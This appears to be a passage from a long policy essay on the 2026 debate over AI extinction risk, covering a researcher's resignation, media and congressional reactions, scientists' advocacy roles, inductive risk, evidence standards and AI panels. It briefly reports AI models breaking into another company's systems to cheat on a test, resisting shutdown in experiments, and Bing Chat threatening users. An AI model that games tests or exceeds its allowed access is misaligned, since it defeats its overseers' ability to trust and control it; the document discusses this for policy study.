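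Hubinger replied within hours with his estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the general public, found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. Marks added that concern tends to grow with seniority. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) cautioned that Hubinger's number was a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Hubinger later stressed that current models pose little such risk.

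Media coverage conveyed these qualifications poorly. The Los Angeles Times column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) attributed the 10 percent figure to Coxon. On the BBC's Newsnight the next day, Hinton called the figure not unreasonable, and Victoria Derbyshire replied only "Wow. Oh my god". Coxon gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News, and told CNN's Anderson Cooper that there was no risk of extinction at present. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his first post received over 170 million views. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of readers was smaller.

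Politicians responded within a day. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show, and Democratic Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" in favour of his bill to require a way of shutting AI systems down. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected emergency action because he feared losing the race with China, and that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

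Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, and Altman and Musk agreed within hours. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But his company, Anthropic, was less bold in private. In October someone leaked a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Zvi, in *AI #191*, describes as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker.

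### Objections to the messenger and to the coverage

Some critics questioned Coxon's motives. Right-wing commentators called him a plant, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, claims that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist network before he joined either company and that the network helped him time his exit. Coxon told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation beforehand to promote the announcement, a statement that Althouse (2026) reports with some suspicion in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal, and suspects that he also told safety campaigners in advance, which would be normal practice.

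If the publicity was planned, the people who spread the post in the first hour were not independent judges of it.

NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that later that month Ng told Bloomberg TV he was dismayed by a new "wave of PR". He suspected that the motives were again publicity and influence over regulation. This explanation fits a company with shares to sell better than it fits an employee who had just given up his shares.

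The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blames their interviewers. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, he cited the OpenAI break-in, and nobody asked whether he had anything more. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached 10 percent, either. Ball also faults Sanders for saying that only a "moron" would ignore such experts. Ball is right that Hinton's prize can't justify so strong a claim, though Sanders would have been right to say only that the experts' fear was a good reason to investigate.

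Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with insiders treated as authorities and critics included only as sceptics. An older study supports part of her complaint. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 British news articles about AI from 2018 and found that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Industry's share may have changed since ChatGPT's release years later.

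Journalists also have a practical reason to rely on insiders. Senén Barro, a Spanish computer scientist, says in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) that a lack of public investment has left academic research behind the most advanced systems. If only company staff can work with the strongest models, only they can have contributory expertise in them. The wider range of experts that Bender recommends could help journalists report on AI's effects on society, but could not tell them what an unreleased model can do.

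Marcus thought that Coxon was well placed to describe the thinking inside the two companies and that Hubinger's reply was good corroboration, but he saw no reason to think that either of them knew how AI would kill everyone. An interviewer who made the same distinction could have asked Coxon what his colleagues had said, and then asked a virologist or a specialist in military logistics about extinction.

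### How much the post caused

Much of what followed Coxon's post was already under way when it appeared. Qubit's *Bernie Sanders benyújtja a szuperintelligencia tiltását és az AI-fejlesztések szüneteltetését célzó törvényjavaslatot* (2026) dates the announcement of Bernie Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban to 3 September.

| Response | Date | Earlier cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's proposed ban | Announced 3 September | Came before the post |
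| Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | 10 September | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Luna's request for a special session | By 11 September | None reported |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | 12 September | He cited the break-in and self-improving AI |

OpenAI had also published warnings over the previous weekend. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, writes that Coxon's post at first made little impression on him because it repeated what OpenAI's chief scientist had just said. Hubinger had been making similar statements for years.

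Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that the world was in peril drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centres. By September, 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them quickly, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. But the cases also differ because neither Leike nor Sharma predicted that AI might kill everyone by 2030, and no senior colleague replied to either with a probability of extinction.

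Luck probably helped too. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands from several copies of one website. When visitors could see what earlier visitors had chosen, different songs became hits on different copies. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but much of the rest depended on chance. Lichtenberg applies the same idea to Coxon, using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the post's reach is not evidence that its claims are true.

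Most likely, the summer's events made a political reaction probable, and the post determined its timing and subject. Without Coxon, Congress might well have spent September discussing hacking by AI agents, which Hawley was investigating, rather than extinction.

### From opinion to law

Public worry about AI was already high. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the Statement on AI Risk all came between those dates, but ChatGPT was also spreading then. The share was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, although experts continued to issue warnings. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 call, 64 percent of Americans wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was proven safe, or never.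 The institute was campaigning for that position, but the poll suggests that Coxon was addressing people who mostly agreed with him.

In experiments, telling people that experts agree has modest effects. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the message that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, using 10,527 participants in 27 countries. The message greatly improved estimates of how many scientists agree, but it raised worry only slightly and did not directly raise support for public action. A similar message about extinction from AI should have less effect, because there is no such agreement among experts.

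Experts can influence officials more when they recommend something cheap and specific. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' towns 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. Hinton and Coxon asked for far more, without comparable evidence that what they proposed would work.

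Even a fairly specific proposal can fail for reasons that have little to do with experts. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control. Any senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. The House left for a seven-week recess before the November elections. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law to control the most advanced AI.

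## Norms for scientific disagreement when policy is at stake

When Hinton told members of Congress in September that they had about a year to act, he gave them a forecast and a recommendation in the same sentence. Scholars of science and politics disagree about whether scientists should combine the two. Some want scientists to supply facts and leave the decisions to others. Others reply that because scientists have authority, they share responsibility for the consequences of a mistaken warning or reassurance.

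### Four roles for a scientist

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2007) argues that scientists can choose how to take part in politics, and he describes four ideal types. This report adds the examples from the AI dispute.

| Role | What the scientist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of policy | A mathematician who studies why neural networks learn |
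| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | An evaluator who reports whether a model can find unknown software flaws |
| Issue advocate | Argues for fewer options, often only one | A campaigner for a moratorium |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options, or adds to them | A committee that compares a moratorium, licensing, chip controls and resilience |

People who signed the pause letter or the call to prohibit superintelligence acted as issue advocates, because they endorsed a particular policy. The Statement on AI Risk is harder to classify. It says that reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority", which is a judgement about what governments ought to do. Its signatories were advocating a place for the risk on the policy agenda, but they could favour anything from more research to a ban. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023)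 notes that a committee of the British Parliament put the "existential challenge" of AI on a list of twelve matters for policymakers that same year.

Pielke considers open advocacy noble, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as if it followed from the science alone. Both sides of the AI debate can do this, whether by saying "the science shows that we must stop building AI" or "there is no scientific proof of danger, so we need no law". Both statements depend on an unstated judgement about which risks are worth taking.

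In a later summary, Pielke writes that a single person can rarely be an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything that matters. He recommends committees instead, but they can also fail by his standard. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he accuses the UN's climate panel of stealth advocacy.

He also thinks an expert's proper role depends on the decision. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they mainly need an expert to tell them where it is heading. People who disagree about abortion have different values, which no expert can reconcile for them. Extinction from AI resembles the tornado in that nearly everyone wants to avoid it, but experts disagree about whether the threat is real. The remedies also raise conflicts over values, such as how much medical progress to give up for safety.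 This may be why the signatories feel entitled to issue a warning while their critics see ordinary politics.

### How much evidence a warning needs

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

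Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before they exploded the first atomic bomb, since some had feared an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of such a reaction had been above about three in a million. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI is more than a thousand times higher. But the physicists could calculate their risk from tested laws, and one of them, Hans Bethe, later insisted that the calculations had ruled out the disaster.

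Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded CSER, applies Rudner's argument to AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is worse. Price thinks extinction warnings should be treated like possible heart attacks. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that its editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

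Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated it at closer to one in 100. For AI, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

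The *Challenger* case is a good argument against contempt for people who give unwelcome warnings. It is less helpful for deciding how cautious to be about AI, because the engineers had designed the boosters themselves, and waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm. A long halt to AI would do much more harm, including lost lives if Bostrom is right about medicine. Weak evidence can justify a warning that leads only to more research, because little is lost if the warning is wrong, but a warning that leads to a moratorium needs stronger evidence.

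How strong the evidence must be also depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose a precaution is worth taking once the probability of disaster passes 1 percent. Someone who starts at 5 percent needs no further evidence. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent needs evidence about ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't, and someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence about 10,000 times as likely. Two people who care equally about human survival can therefore react quite differently to the Hugging Face break-in without either being careless.

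### Who should decide

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. This is attractive in a democracy because scientists are not elected. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value.

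In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas gives the more practical reply that scientists make risky choices long before they announce anything. In one set of experiments, toxicologists fed rats dioxin, a pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancer. Experts who looked at the same slides at different times disagreed about some of them. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks a false alarm, while calling it cancer-free risks missing evidence that dioxin is harmful. Regulators saw only the totals, so they could not make that choice themselves.

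People who test AI systems face the same difficulty. An evaluator reading an agent's log may find a line that could be a plan to deceive the user or just a muddled note. If a legislator later hears that a model deceived people in 12 percent of tests, that figure depends on how the evaluator classified such cases. Evaluators could report two totals, one that counts every doubtful case as deception and one that counts none. Elected representatives could then decide how much risk the public should bear.

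*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems are safe, as drug companies do with their drugs. It also suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could judge particular claims, since AI safety researchers and their critics both have biases. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a similar "science court" in the 1960s. A jury might do well on a narrow claim, such as whether a model resisted shutdown in an experiment. It would have more trouble with the probability of extinction, which no field trains people to estimate.

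### Whether values would then settle facts

If moral concern can lower the standard of proof, people who dread AI might come to believe in the danger because it would be terrible, and people who profit from AI might demand proof that nobody could supply. To prevent this, the philosopher Isaac Levi wanted scientists to apply the same rules of inference whatever the stakes.

In *Values in Science*, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself the reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to do an experiment that would make monkeys suffer. In an indirect role, it only helps determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. Douglas allows values only the indirect role when scientists interpret evidence. On her account, the horror of extinction is a reason to act on weaker evidence, but not a reason to think extinction is likely. Similarly, the hope that superintelligence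 will cure cancer is not a reason to think it is safe.

Another philosopher, Kevin Elliott, objects that outsiders can't see which role a value played in someone's reasoning, and that the person may not know either. Douglas answers that outsiders can watch how the person responds to new evidence. A scientist whose view never changes either cares about only one kind of error or is treating a value as evidence, and in both cases others have grounds not to rely on that scientist.

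Pinker passes part of this test, since he changed his mind about language models and about companies' recklessness. Hinton does too, because he shortened his forecasts as the models improved. Neither group changed its forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, but this reflects less badly on the participants than it seems to, because they exchanged arguments and saw little new evidence.

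Probability theory makes the test stricter. If an event would raise your estimate, its absence must lower it. Suppose you put the danger at 10 percent, think there is a 20 percent chance of a serious break-in by AI agents this year, and would raise your estimate to 18 percent if one happened. After a year without one, your estimate must fall to 8 percent, because 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. Anyone who took the Hugging Face break-in as confirmation should have been ready to find a quiet summer mildly reassuring. Sceptics who would have cited a quiet summer in their favour should have become more worried after the break-in.

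Critics of the AI companies also argue from inductive risk. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI can do social harm by favouring some goals and some people over others, so social and political values should influence how researchers define it. The argument therefore isn't limited to people who fear extinction, and anyone who makes an influential claim must consider who would be harmed if the claim were wrong.

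### Manufactured doubt

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described a deliberate abuse of scientific caution in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A few prominent American physicists, often working with industry or with think tanks opposed to regulation, disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. They only needed to persuade journalists and politicians that the scientific argument was still going on. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

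In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) see a similar pattern in demands for more evidence before governments regulate AI. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess the subjects. The quotations come from a doctor talking to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer writing about the climate in 1990, and Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

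Critics of extinction warnings make the same accusation against the other side. Kayser-Bril compares AI executives to tobacco executives, and the *Nature* editorial that Price criticises called the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand" that attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Both sides think industry is hiding dangers, but critics of the warnings think it does so by promoting an imaginary one.

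Similar wording is poor evidence for either charge, because honest scientists with weak data also ask for more research. The tobacco companies' doubt was dishonest because their own research had shown them the danger, as internal documents later proved, and most independent experts already agreed. Experts have reached no such agreement about extinction from AI. No comparable documents have shown that an AI company's leaders privately believe in a danger they deny in public, or privately dismiss one they warn about. The tobacco comparison fits better where good evidence of harm already exists, or where a company screens its researchers' findings, as former OpenAI employees have alleged.

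The history of the ozone layer shows that governments can reasonably act before damage appears. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But Molina and Rowland relied on chemistry that other laboratories could check, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the gases. People who predict extinction from AI have no theory as well tested, and a ban on advanced AI would be far more expensive.

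### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In 2024 a group of 17 researchers, led by Bommasani and including Narayanan, similarly argued that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues accept the value of evidence but argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will systematically neglect some dangers.

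Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published an account of the decisions that caused it. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure, and an openly racist sentence is easier to count than a subtle stereotype. Rare disasters leave no evidence until they happen. *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded, but a shuttle with a one in ten chance of failure on each flight would survive nine flights 39 percent of the time.

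Demands for proof can hurt either camp. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Gebru and Buolamwini have spent years collecting such evidence, so they have as much reason as Bengio to ask who sets the standard of proof.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, from process rules, which govern how it does it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on packets is a process rule. They argue that a lack of information can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing information. They list 15 such process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident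 reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

These rules would also change what companies choose to find out. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer might show the document to a jury. Without a duty to keep records, a company can be safer in court if it never looks for hazards. The proposal's weak point is its estimate of the burden of compliance. Casper and colleagues consider the harm from some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration but less so for outside assessments, which take time and expose trade secrets.

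The two groups have since moved closer. In *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 others proposed ways for governments to generate evidence. They wanted incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, and monitoring of harm afterwards. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. They acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used demands for evidence to delay action. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 article did not disclose five authors' ties to AI companies. The *Science* article lists such ties.

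They still disagree about how much evidence should come before costly measures such as licensing. The Hugging Face break-in supports what they agree on. The public learned about it because the models attacked another company, which noticed. If OpenAI's network had contained the models, OpenAI could have kept the attempt secret, and outsiders would not have learned about the most informative incident of the year.

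### Scientific panels and dissent

Governments have also asked panels of scientists to assess the evidence. The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio led 96 experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, and the first full edition was published in January 2025. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* describes procedures under which the authors should say where and why experts disagree. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, calls the report the best synthesis available. He adds that experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that somebody else would have to bring them to agreement because the report's purpose is to gather evidence.

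The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, represents "a broad consensus", although no member has to endorse every point. It describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may lose their chance to act if they wait for the evidence to become clear. Bengio added that science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Science can't give such a guarantee for any powerful technology, so his remark doesn't indicate how likely the harm is.

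In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to the smooth consensus in the panel's report. The panel's forty experts come from different fields and must disagree about a good deal, and documenting disagreement is part of their mandate, but readers can't tell what they argued about or how they settled it. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, yet relies on developers' figures for what AI can do. The criticism does not come from hostile outsiders, since Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

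Their other concern is money. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assesses (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026). Other bodies handle this better. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before they meet. Undisclosed interests give the panel's opponents an easy reason to ignore its findings, even though they don't make those findings wrong.

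The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that three members criticised apocalyptic talk about AI on 21 September, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people described AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about. Bengio said that anyone who shouts invites someone else to shout just as loudly, and he wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate.

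Bengio has spent three years warning about extinction, so he clearly doesn't share the interest Barral's employer has in public calm. But he holds two of Pielke's roles at once, since he leads both international assessments and has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He does this openly, so it isn't stealth advocacy. A legislator who opposes a ban may still wonder whether the assessments favour one, especially since Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel gives catastrophic risk much more room than existing harms. Bengio could remove the doubt by giving up campaigning while he chairs, though the public would then lose one of its best-informed advocates.

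At the launch, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to the United Nations transcript. This made the panel's position harder because, although a politician is entitled to say so, listeners could easily take it for one of the panel's findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, such bodies must balance governments' desire for assessments that take account of politics with scientists' desire for freedom from political influence, and a panel that fails to do so loses its authority.

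Bommasani would start with NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. He suggests a permanent working group, a special category for policy papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He would begin with technical questions, such as which tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to, or whether the computing power used in training is a good guide to danger. The conference's members are well qualified to answer these questions but have no special knowledge of biology or war. Bommasani concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money.

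### What climate science has that AI lacks

These panels take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Its scientists reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. They describe any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms, so "very likely" always means a probability of at least 90 percent. Governments then review the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

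Critics of this process say that it favours numbers everybody can accept and plays down extreme outcomes. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of the ice sheets' flow into the sea, because the authors could not agree on how to estimate it. This was a serious omission, and a similar one in an assessment of AI would leave out the extreme outcomes that are the main subject of the dispute.

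Climate scientists have thermometer records since the mid-19th century, ice cores that go back 800,000 years, and physics that anyone can test. They can run a model on the past century and compare the result with what happened. An AI panel can do something similar for forecasts of capability, which have usually been too low, but there has been no AI takeover against which to test a model of one. The panel could sensibly use the IPCC's fixed terms for uncertainty when it reports on capabilities and incidents. On extinction, it would do better to publish the range of its members' estimates with their reasons, and to say that confidence in all of them is low.

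### Staged debates and adversarial collaboration

In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell against. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and the sceptics gained a few points. The series declares the side that gains votes the winner, so LeCun and Mitchell won though most of the audience still disagreed with them. This makes Pinker's refusal to debate Alexander look sensible. The event did let thousands of people hear four leading scientists answer one another, which few research papers do.

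The psychologist Daniel Kahneman favoured a method he called adversarial collaboration. Two opponents design a study together, agree in advance on what each result would mean, and publish jointly, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. Kahneman had found in 2010 that people's everyday happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit in 2021. The two then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that happiness kept rising for most people but levelled off among the unhappiest fifth. A debate would probably not have shown how each was partly right.

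The method needs two theories that predict different results in a feasible experiment. That rules out testing extinction itself, but not the claims behind it. LeCun expects AI to have only the aims its designers give it, while Bostrom expects a capable agent to gather resources for almost any long task. They could give agents ordinary office work and a chance to take passwords and computing power they had not been offered. If no agent took anything in 1,000 trials, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000. A company that ran a million such tasks a day could still have up to about 3,000 incidents daily.

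MIRI would object that studying agents with no real chance of seizing power reveals little about agents that have one. Researchers in an adversarial collaboration have to address such objections before the experiment starts, by asking MIRI which result, if any, would change its view. The Forecasting Research Institute did roughly this with its 22 participants and found that even their best question would close little of the gap between the two groups. That was disappointing, but both groups learned where more evidence would be wasted.

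### Duties both sides could accept

Disclosing interests is the easiest duty to agree on, and it should cover more than company shares. A grant from Coefficient Giving, a salary from Google, and a book or newsletter whose sales depend on alarm or scepticism could each affect what someone says. Disclosure lets readers decide how much independent support a claim needs, though it doesn't refute anybody. Navaie asks safety researchers to name their funders, and their critics could easily do the same.

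Most public statements about AI would be better if speakers separated findings from extrapolation, as Bengio does. In the Hugging Face break-in, the finding is that OpenAI's models broke into another company to cheat on a test. The claim that more capable models will do such things when people try to stop them is an extrapolation, and the claim that they could kill everyone is a much larger one. A speaker may believe all three, but should say where the evidence ends. The same applies to a sceptic who moves from "current models can't do this" to "no model ever will".

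People should also say what would change their minds, and choose something they could observe in time to inform policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's test, strong AGI in wide use within a decade, is clear, but the result could come too late. So would the evidence for a campaigner who would be reassured only by a superintelligence that had already proved harmless. It would be better to name a result that could arrive within a year or two, such as the outcome of an experiment both sides have agreed on.

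The duty to admit mistakes works only if opponents respect it. Pinker did what a good scientist should when he admitted that he had underestimated language models, but his old forecasts are still his opponents' most effective argument against him. If the main result of admitting a mistake is being reminded of it indefinitely, public intellectuals will make vaguer predictions and admit fewer mistakes. Opponents who quote a failed forecast should also quote the correction.
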